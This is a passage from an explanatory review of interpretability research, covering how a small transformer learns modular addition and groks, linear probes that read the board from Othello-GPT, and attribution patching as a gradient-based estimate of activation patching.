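| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The network can widen these gaps by scaling everything up. Nanda had not thought of this algorithm before finding it in the weights.

### Evidence from weights and ablations

The main tool was the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Out of 56 possible frequencies, the embedding has noticeable weight on only six, and the later layers use five of those. This is evidence that the network works by using waves, because a network that worked in some other way would probably have weight spread over all 56 frequencies. The transform alone would not be evidence, since it can be applied to any list of 113 numbers.

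The same five frequencies appear throughout the network. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons each respond almost entirely to one frequency. The matrix that maps the neurons to the logits is a combination of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, to within 0.55 per cent of its size. A weighted sum of the five terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits across every combination of inputs and answers.

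Step 2 is the hardest for a network because multiplying two inputs is not a linear operation. Attention heads can do it because they multiply the vectors they move by attention weights. Two of the four heads do this for one frequency each, while the other two seem only to amplify the embeddings. Nanda found it very surprising that the MLP neurons also contribute products, even though they only replace negative inputs with zero.

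All of this is observation. The researchers then altered the network to check that it depends on these parts:

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the neuron activations along the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neuron activations | 5.27 |

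Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Deleting everything except those directions improves the network, probably because the deleted part includes leftovers from memorisation, which are useless on new pairs.

The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, and the researchers could check all of them, so no untested input could overturn the account. Few claims about neural networks are this secure. But the account covers a single set of weights. It doesn't establish that another network would learn the same algorithm, or explain why training leads to it. The account is also incomplete for this network. The remaining 79 neurons fit the wave formulas less well, and Nanda couldn't explain why one group of neurons is active on every input.

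The post already contained most of this, including the algorithm, the sparse embedding, the neuron clusters and the 95 per cent fit. The post described looking at several models "but not exhaustively". The paper added the systematic ablations and many more networks. Four more networks trained from different random starting weights each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from network to network. Networks with two layers, other moduli or more training data also used variants of the algorithm if they had trained with weight decay and generalised. The fit varied, however, and in a network trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, the cosine terms explained only 64 per cent of the variance in the logits.

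### Measuring progress before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers could look for it in copies of the network saved during training. They used two measures. For restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the logits, which shows how well the network would do with the general algorithm alone. For excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training data. Removing them should raise the loss a lot if the network depends on the algorithm, but hardly at all if it has memorised its examples, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies.

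Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High | Rises |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Rises | Starts to fall | Falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling | Falls sharply |

The general algorithm therefore develops gradually during the long plateau, but test loss stays high because the memorised answers still interfere with the output. The algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does to reach the same training loss, so weight decay favours it. Once the algorithm works well enough, weight decay removes the memorised answers and test loss drops.

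The post already had both measures, although it called restricted loss "trig loss" and divided training into overlapping stages. The paper added a measure of how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies, and framed the analysis in terms of "progress measures", quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces that idea to research by Boaz Barak and colleagues on a different toy problem.

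Both measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so nobody could have used them to predict the jump. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to tell when it will happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers still typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, and grokking remains the most complete demonstration of this approach.

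### The link to phase changes

Nanda's most prominent claim in the post was that grokking is what a phase change looks like when training data is limited. A phase change here means a sudden drop in loss after a plateau. When the network trained on 95 per cent of the pairs, training and test loss dropped suddenly and at the same time. With less data and with weight decay, the network memorised first and test loss dropped later.

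Nanda found the same pattern in three other tasks: adding five-digit numbers, continuing repeated sequences, and picking out the largest entry in a list. Five-digit addition showed grokking with 700 examples, a number Nanda found by trial and error. With unlimited data there was no grokking, but the loss on each of the six output digits had its own sudden drop.

The post suggested that these drops occur because an algorithm with several parts is useful only when the parts work together. At first there is little pressure to improve any of them, but as one part gets better, improving the others helps more, and learning speeds up. Nanda also suggested that the smooth loss curves of large models might be the sum of many small phase changes, in which case dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. The post called this highly speculative, and most of the discussion ended up in the paper's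 appendices.

In the paper's experiments, grokking occurred only under narrow conditions. The network grokked when trained on 30 to 50 per cent of the pairs. With 60 per cent or more it generalised immediately, and with 10 or 20 per cent it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. For addition modulo 401, the researchers found no setting that produced delayed generalisation. Nanda later reviewed the post on the forum, called grokking a fragile, transitional state, and wrote that people often overrate it as an insight into how language models learn. His caution seems right, because large language models rarely see the same text many times.

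### Rival explanations and a withdrawn objection

Beren Millidge had suggested that a network drifts at random among the many settings that fit its training data until it reaches one that generalises. The steady rise in excluded loss is good evidence against this, at least for the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied. A random walk would be unlikely to build the same algorithm bit by bit over thousands of epochs.

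Vimal Thilak and colleagues had connected grokking with "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss that might throw a network into a new region. Nanda traced the spikes in the one-layer network mostly to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest nonzero loss the program could represent was about 0.00000012. Examples with a smaller loss were rounded to zero and so effectively dropped out of training. More precise arithmetic removed the spikes from the main run, and the network still grokked. Smaller, rarer spikes remained when Nanda trained on small batches, so rounding doesn't explain all of them. Thilak and colleagues had also seen grokking without weight decay, and the paper suggests that slingshots may play a similar role to weight decay in those cases.

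A commenter on the post argued that the optimiser caused the delay, using the example of a model with 101 weights and 100 training examples. The model can memorise by setting 100 weights to 1, one for each example, or generalise by setting only the last weight to 1. Plain gradient descent moves mostly towards the general solution, because changing the last weight reduces the loss fastest. AdamW rescales the steps so that all weights move at about the same speed, so the model mostly memorises at first. Weight decay then slowly shifts it to the general solution, which has smaller weights overall. On this view, training with other optimisers would show no phase change.

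In January 2023 the commenter withdrew the argument in an edit, because the same rescaling also evens out how strongly each weight resists weight decay. The late shift to the general solution therefore doesn't happen. In the commenter's simulation, the model never grokked. Training favoured the general weight slightly from the start with small random batches, and affected all the weights equally with full batches.

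This removed one argument for attributing the algorithm to the optimiser, but it did not show that the optimiser is irrelevant. The post had listed plain gradient descent as an open question. Later studies at least indicate that the algorithm does not require AdamW. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) trains a two-layer network on modular addition with a very different procedure and also gets wave-shaped weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares several learning rules on the task. The logits of networks trained with different rules correlate at 0.43 to 0.47, about the same as those of networks that share a rule and differ only in their random starting weights (0.45).

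Vikrant Varma and colleagues developed the idea of competition between memorising and generalising circuits into a theory with testable predictions. They argue that the circuits differ in how large their weights must be to reach low loss, and that memorising requires larger weights as the training set grows. A network that has already grokked should therefore go back to memorising if it is trained further on less than some critical amount of data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this "ungrokking" among the predictions that the researchers confirmed. The confirmed prediction is stronger evidence than the explanation in Nanda's post, which he had fitted to results he already had. The review also describes work by Ziming Liu and colleagues, who could cause or prevent grokking by controlling the size of a network's starting weights, including on non-arithmetic tasks.

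### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues at MIT made the first serious challenge to the post's algorithm as a general account. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), they trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some of them used a different algorithm. They named the post's algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

In the Pizza algorithm, the network also places $a$ and $b$ on a circle, but then it simply averages the two points. The average lies inside the circle, at

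$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

Its direction depends on half the summed angle. The network doubles that angle using absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. MLP neurons can easily compute absolute values, so there is no need to multiply the inputs. The resulting score is approximately

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

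The first factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and the second is the Clock's score. When the inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average falls near the centre, so the score is close to zero for every candidate answer. The network handles these cases with other circles.

The extra factor makes it possible to tell the two algorithms apart by their logits. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. They then varied the strength of attention from zero to normal. Networks with weak attention tended to use the Pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention tended to use the Clock. The boundary was fairly sharp and moved as the networks got wider.

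Many networks did not fit either description neatly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and among networks with two to four layers, between 6 and 12 per cent did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. These results do not affect the post's account of its own network, but they show that small transformers do not all learn modular addition in the same way.

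### Other groups and a common description

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members and undoing the result. All the ways to reorder a list also form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda proposed that networks learn to combine the members of any group with a generalised version of the post's algorithm, which uses matrices in place of rotations. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then analysed networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different mechanism based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks that a group can be divided into.

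McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to bring these findings together in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 90. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, and the two cosets share only one number in that range.

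A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful cosets of this kind, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate ones. A neuron with a given frequency is active when the answer falls within a band of neighbouring numbers on that frequency's circle, and combining bands from several circles leaves one answer. The table for 70 + 60 shows the same effect, since 25 is very close to the correct answer, 17, on one circle and almost opposite it on another. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan. McCracken and colleagues found the pattern in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

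Nanda's post reported that a simple MLP trained on the task had neurons for every possible frequency, whereas the transformer used only five. McCracken and colleagues show that adding either a trainable embedding or more layers sharply reduces the number of frequencies, though they say they don't know why.

The broader description covers more networks partly because it is less specific. It leaves open whether a given network multiplies or averages its inputs, which is how the Clock and the Pizza differed. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping group, disputes that difference. The researchers downloaded the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples. In both, the inputs to the neurons of a single frequency formed the flat disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. Hundreds of new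 networks gave nearly the same result with and without trainable attention, and the researchers conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

The dispute concerns step 2 of the post's algorithm. The new experiments used addition modulo 59, with 90 per cent of the pairs for training and much weaker weight decay, so they don't directly test the network that Nanda analysed. In that network, two attention heads computed products, and the Clock's formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. The waves, the sum over several frequencies and the ablation results hold whichever account of step 2 is right.

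### Why training finds waves, and the limits of a tiny model

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that reading an algorithm from finished weights does not explain why training produced it. The fact that waves can represent modular addition doesn't imply that gradient descent has to find them. For a simpler, two-layer network, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. This fits a guess in the post that training strengthens useful fragments already present at the start. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis to other groups. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that one neuron trained alone, without weight decay, need not settle on a single frequency.

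The method has been harder to extend to other settings than the result. The analysis took a lot of manual work and depended on a task with a clean mathematical structure and a complete list of inputs. Nanda later warned in a review that the techniques were very specific to modular addition and that people underestimate the jump to even a one-layer language model. The circuit also appears in slightly richer settings. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a model trained on compositional arithmetic in which the inputs to one second-layer neuron almost perfectly match the theoretical wave pattern for frequency 11.

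## Othello: probes that read the board from a network's activations

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) reported that they could read the position of every disc from the network's activations, but only with a non-linear probe. Nanda's post of March 2023 showed that a linear probe also works if it labels discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

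Nanda and Lieberum had read a network's weights to work out how it adds. The Othello researchers instead started with something their network might plausibly compute, the state of the board, and searched the activations for it. Their results therefore depended on how they chose to describe the board.

### A network that never saw a board

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. A disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colours requires keeping track of the flips.

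Othello-GPT has eight layers, a residual stream 512 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. The random-game copy's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship copy and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained a further copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

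They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The non-linear probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. The table gives the error rate at the best layer in each case.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network serves as a control because its activations also carry information about the moves. A probe powerful enough to work out the board from that information should have succeeded there too. It didn't, so training must have added something. The control doesn't show how much of the board computation the probe still did itself on the trained network.

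To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations. They chose a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the original board. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they compared those with the network's top eight predictions and counted both missing and wrong moves. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

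This was good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board to choose its moves. Li and colleagues also concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". That was a problem for much interpretability research, which looks for meaningful directions in a network's activations. Nanda distrusted the result because gradient descent is so powerful that it can push a network far from its normal operation. He guessed that the probe was computing the board from simpler features that the network stored linearly.

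### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda began by using activation patching and examining individual neurons, and noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was about to move, but to the opposite colours when White was. In both cases, the disc on E2 belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and the disc on D1 belongs to the opponent ("theirs"). The network predicts both players' moves, and both follow the same rules, so it can use the same computations for both if it encodes discs as "mine" and "theirs".

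The legal opening below shows how this affects a single square, D5, which starts the game with a white disc. Suppose the activations contain a direction whose value $m$ is +1 when the disc on D5 belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent.

| Move just played | Next to move | Disc on D5 | For the next player | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black C5, flips D5 | White | Black | Theirs | −1 |
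| 2. White E6 | Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| 3. Black F5 | White | Black | Theirs | −1 |
| 4. White C6, flips D5 | Black | White | Theirs | −1 |
| 5. Black C7 | White | White | Mine | +1 |
| 6. White B7 | Black | White | Theirs | −1 |

The disc is black for three moves and then white for three, but $m$ goes through −1, +1, −1 both times, so a probe can't use it to predict the disc's colour across all six positions. On the positions where Black moves next (after moves 2, 4 and 6), $m$ is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, so a linear probe works perfectly. A linear probe with the opposite sign works on the other three positions.

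Telling the probe whose turn it is doesn't help. Let $t$ be +1 when Black moves next and −1 when White does. The disc is black whenever $m$ and $t$ have the same sign. A linear probe computes a score

$$s = w_1 m + w_2 t + b$$

and should give a positive score for black and a negative one for white. The two black cases are $(m,t) = (1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and their scores add up to $2b$. The two white cases are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and their scores also add up to $2b$. The probe would need $2b$ to be positive and negative at once, so no choice of weights works. A probe with a hidden layer can combine $m$ and $t$ correctly, and Nanda suspected that Li's non-linear probe had learned to do this.

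Nanda trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Both were nearly perfect. Each also worked fairly well on the other player's turns once Nanda swapped the labels, though less well in the corners. The directions the two probes learned were almost exact opposites. The test was somewhat easier than Li's, because Nanda left out the first and last five moves of every game.

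### Editing the board with one vector

If the network represents the board linearly, editing that representation should not require gradient descent. Nanda measured the component of the residual stream after layer 4 along the "mine or theirs" direction for one square, then reversed that component's sign. In the first position Nanda tried, the network switched to moves that were legal on the edited board.

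Other positions needed a different layer or a stronger edit, and newly legal moves often remained less likely than other legal moves. Nanda gave an example in which the log probability of a newly legal move rose from −11 to −4 (about 0.002 per cent to 2 per cent), while moves that had been legal all along were at about 13 per cent. Nanda had only a few such cases and no systematic benchmark, and called the interventions the weakest part of the weekend project.

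The benchmark comes from the follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). It used the copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games and tested its probes on 1,000 complete games that they had not seen in training. A single linear probe could now cover both players' turns because it labeled discs relative to the player whose turn it was.

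| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of each square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white and empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white and empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours and empty | 99.6% |

They repeated Li's intervention test on 1,000 cases but simply added the probe's direction to the residual stream at every layer. They also tried erasing a disc, which Li and colleagues had not done. The figures are average errors per position.

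| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient descent on the non-linear probe | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a vector is therefore at least as effective as the more complicated method, but an edit at a single layer was often not enough. Nanda and colleagues suggested that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or that the network compensates for the edit.

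A linear representation also makes it easier to trace where information comes from, because a projection of the residual stream is a sum of contributions from each earlier component. Nanda and colleagues used this to show how the network finds the empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer copy the earlier moves to the current position, and a square that appears among them cannot be empty. The probe separates empty from occupied squares with 76.8 per cent accuracy before these heads act and 98.9 per cent just after. Nanda and colleagues also found directions that represent which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting such a direction made the network behave as if the flip had not happened, though less reliably, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the edit.

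From about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, which does not fit a simple account in which it computes the board first and then the moves. Few empty squares remain by then and more of them are legal, so simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves. But editing the board in the network's activations still changed its predictions late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the network has several circuits for choosing moves and uses the board to refine earlier guesses.

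### What the post corrected

The post corrected the claim that the representation is essentially non-linear, but it strengthened the main finding that the network tracks the board and uses it to predict moves. A linear probe can do much less computation than a non-linear one, so the network must have done more of the computation itself. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their results did not contradict the original paper.

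Li's measurements were also correct, since linear probes do fail to find the colours. But it was a mistake to infer from this that no linear representation existed, because a failed probe is evidence only against the particular property it was trained to find.

Chris Olah had expected this outcome. According to Nanda's post, he had recorded a prediction that the non-linear probe was computing the board from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, believed the representation itself was non-linear. Nanda learned of their discussion only later. Wattenberg then joined Nanda and Andrew Lee on the follow-up paper, for which Lee ran all the experiments.

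Wattenberg offered an analogy that makes the distinction between linear and non-linear representations less absolute. Suppose a network calculates gravity and one of its neurons encodes the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. Whether researchers call a representation linear therefore depends partly on which quantity they have in mind.

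Recent accounts of Othello-GPT include the correction. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that the original non-linear probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board, and that the network represents the board linearly only when the squares are coded as "mine" or "yours".

### Later tests of the probes

Other researchers have reproduced the linear result. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) rebuilt the linear probes and reported nearly perfect edits. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Hazineh and colleagues found linear representations of the board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and clearer ones in deeper networks. *MetaOthello* (2026) applies the probes and interventions to newly trained networks, some of which learned several variants of the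 game at once.

High accuracy can mislead if much of the answer is obvious from the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how well one can predict the board without working out any flips. Garg gave standard classifiers the available facts about each square, such as whether anyone had played there, which player it was and how long ago, and tested them on new random games. The classifiers labelled squares as black, white or empty with 80 per cent accuracy. Garg's linear colour probe reached only 74 per cent, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network computes flips. Li's linear probe, with an error of 20.4 per cent, also did no better than these classifiers.

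Garg then expressed each probe's accuracy as a share of the possible improvement over this baseline:

$$\frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{1 - \text{baseline accuracy}}.$$

For "mine", "theirs" and empty, the baseline scored 81 per cent and the linear probe 98.6 per cent, which is 92 per cent of the possible improvement. The non-linear colour probe achieved only 45 per cent, though Garg trained it on far fewer positions than Li and colleagues had used. The linear probe's result is the best available evidence that it reads the effects of flips and not just who played where. Garg notes that a baseline with rough rules for guessing flips would score higher, which would reduce the probe's advantage.

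In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to avoid probes. They trained seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello games. With the full set of random games, all of them chose illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when they had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's and found that the activations were very similar. They called this considerably stronger evidence that language models learn the board. However, the comparison is less direct than a probe. It used the last hidden layer, where models that predict the same moves are likely to be similar whether or not they represent the same board.

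Researchers still use the original network as a test case. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for a common structure with separate components for squares and colours, instead of an unrelated set of directions for each of the 64 squares. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses the activations after layer 5 to study how to detect illegal moves.

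### A world model or a bag of heuristics

Li and colleagues presented the board as evidence that a sequence model can learn a "world model", meaning an understandable model of the process that produces its training data, rather than a long list of surface correlations. In his post, Nanda agreed that Othello-GPT has one, but warned against assuming the same of large language models. Othello-GPT has only one task, and the board is so useful for it that the network can devote 128 of its 512 dimensions to the squares, while a language model has many other uses for its capacity.

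In July 2024, a group in Nanda's training programme questioned how systematic this world model is. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04 (2024) argued that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. One rule is roughly that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be "theirs". This rule gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers correct the mistake.

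The group found similar rules for choosing moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, each a line of opposing discs with one's own disc at the end. Individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. But when the group removed such neurons from layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by only 1.5 per cent on average. Other neurons may have compensated. Li and colleagues had trained the network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it during training, and Nanda suspected that this had created redundancy.

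*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* called its conclusion a best guess and did not rule out that the network also learns a single compact algorithm. Readers questioned whether a bag of heuristics and an algorithm are really alternatives. One compared the network to a parallel circuit for adding numbers, in which each part does only a trivial logical operation and looking at the parts individually doesn't reveal the algorithm. If a short description generates the whole list of rules, the list may be an algorithm that runs all at once. Another reader pointed out that a transformer cannot update the board move by move, as a person would, because the current board has to be finished by the same layer at which the finished boards for earlier moves become available. The network has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it must combine partial results.

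The heuristics post and the probing papers are compatible. The local rules produce the "mine" and "theirs" values that the linear probes read. The post therefore describes how the network computes the board, which no probe had shown. But it also gives a reason to doubt that the network has learned Othello's rules in a general form. The group suggested that the network's few illegal moves might be rare cases where the heuristics fail.

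Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested the network's behaviour without looking at its activations. They first explained why a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players continue until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time because columns are rarely full.

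Their own tests compare whole continuations of a game. If two different openings lead to the same board, a model that tracks the board should accept the same continuations after both. If the boards differ, it should recognise continuations that are legal on only one of them. They also randomly replaced some of the network's moves with other legal moves and checked whether it could still complete the game legally.

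| Othello-GPT trained on | Same board: continuations match | Different boards: precision | Different boards: recall | Legal games with 10% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The network trained on random games, which Nanda and most later researchers studied, easily passes the test on unusual positions. The network trained on championship games fails it, even though Li's non-linear probe recovered the board from its activations with an error of only 9.4 per cent. A probe can therefore recover most of the board from a network that cannot handle unusual positions.

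The score of zero may exaggerate the difference. One mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure, and a continuation counts as accepted only if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1 per cent. When Vafa and colleagues varied this threshold in a similar test on street maps, one model's score ranged from 0.16 to 0.99. The results with replaced moves are more convincing, because the championship network went on to play illegal moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't depend on such thresholds, and warns that probes can make an unsound world model look sound.

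Even a network that always plays legally may not rely on the full board when it learns a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines how models trained on Othello transfer to new tasks whose answers depend on the board. The models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards had the same legal next moves, which suggests that the models had often recovered only enough of the board to work out those moves.

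## Attribution patching: an approximation checked against exact measurement

Attribution patching quickly estimates the results of activation patching, which needs a separate run of the model for each activation a researcher wants to replace. In his post, Nanda showed how to estimate the effects of all possible replacements from three passes through the model.

The estimates are sometimes badly wrong, but anyone can measure the error for a single replacement by running the model once more with that replacement made. The post's claim is therefore easier to check than the claim that Othello-GPT has a world model, because researchers can agree on every measurement of that network and still disagree about whether it has one.

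### The cost of testing every component

In the original sentence from the background section, John gives the bag, and in the corrupted one, Mary does. To find which parts of the smallest GPT-2 are responsible for the different answers, a researcher can patch each part in turn. The model has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers, and the sentence has 14 tokens, so testing every head at every position takes 2,016 runs. Testing every MLP neuron at every position takes 516,096 runs.

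The number of activations grows quickly with the size of the model and the length of the text. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens. One pair of prompts is also rarely enough, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

Patching can run in either direction, and the results can differ. Suppose a model needs two components at once to get the right answer. Copying only one of them from the original run into the corrupted run doesn't restore the right answer, but corrupting either one in the original run ruins it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, and corrupting one has no effect. Nanda mostly patched original activations into the corrupted run, and Kramár and colleagues mostly did the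 opposite. Attribution patching can approximate patching in either direction.

### A straight-line estimate

Let $f(a)$ be the output measure in the corrupted run, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", as a function of one activation $a$. Activation patching changes $a$ from its corrupted value $a_{\text{corr}}$ to its original value $a_{\text{orig}}$ and measures

$$f(a_{\text{orig}}) - f(a_{\text{corr}}).$$

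If the change is small, $f$ is close to a straight line over that range. The effect is then roughly the change in the activation multiplied by the slope:

$$(a_{\text{orig}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla f(a_{\text{corr}}).$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. The gradient $\nabla f$ contains one slope for each entry of the activation vector. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, can produce the gradients for every activation in the network in a single backward pass. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, whereas attribution patching uses gradients with respect to the activations and leaves the weights alone. The whole procedure is:

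1. Run the model on the original sentence and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and store its activations.
3. Run backwards from the output measure on the corrupted sentence and store the gradients.

The rest is subtraction, multiplication and addition. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is roughly four forward passes, however many components there are. For GPT-2-XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each of the 1,200 heads separately at every position would take 120,000 runs. Nanda therefore estimated a 30,000-fold speed-up, but called the comparison somewhat unfair because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then examine only the heads that matter more closely.

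Because the estimate is linear, an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Adding the scores of heads in different layers doesn't give their combined score, because the later head's activation depends on the earlier one's.

The post also extended the method to connections between components. The smallest GPT-2 has 28,512 connections from one head to the query, key or value input of a head in a later layer. A head's queries and keys together determine where it attends, and its values carry the information it moves. A connection's score is the change in the earlier head's output multiplied by the gradient at the later head's input. In the post's example, most connections scored near zero, and the strongest included some already known from earlier work on the same task.

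Kramár and colleagues cite similar formulas that researchers had used since 2016 to decide which parts of a network to delete to make it smaller. Nanda's contribution was to use this formula as a substitute for patching between two prompts.

### When the slope misleads

The estimate fails when the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to the rest of the curve. Suppose that the output is

$$f(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

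which is nearly flat for large negative and large positive $a$ and steep in between.

| Change in $a$ | Exact change in output | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.85 to 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| −6 to 6 | 0.995 | 0.03 |
| 0 to 6 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

In the second row, the patch moves the output from almost 0 to almost 1. The slope at −6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated change is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. A researcher who trusted this estimate would discard a component that controls the output almost completely. Reversing the direction of the patch doesn't help because the curve is equally flat at 6.

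An attention head in a transformer turns its scores into weights with a softmax. If all the other scores stay fixed, the weight on one token follows exactly this curve. A head that gives a token almost no weight in one sentence and almost all its weight in the other is therefore like the second row.

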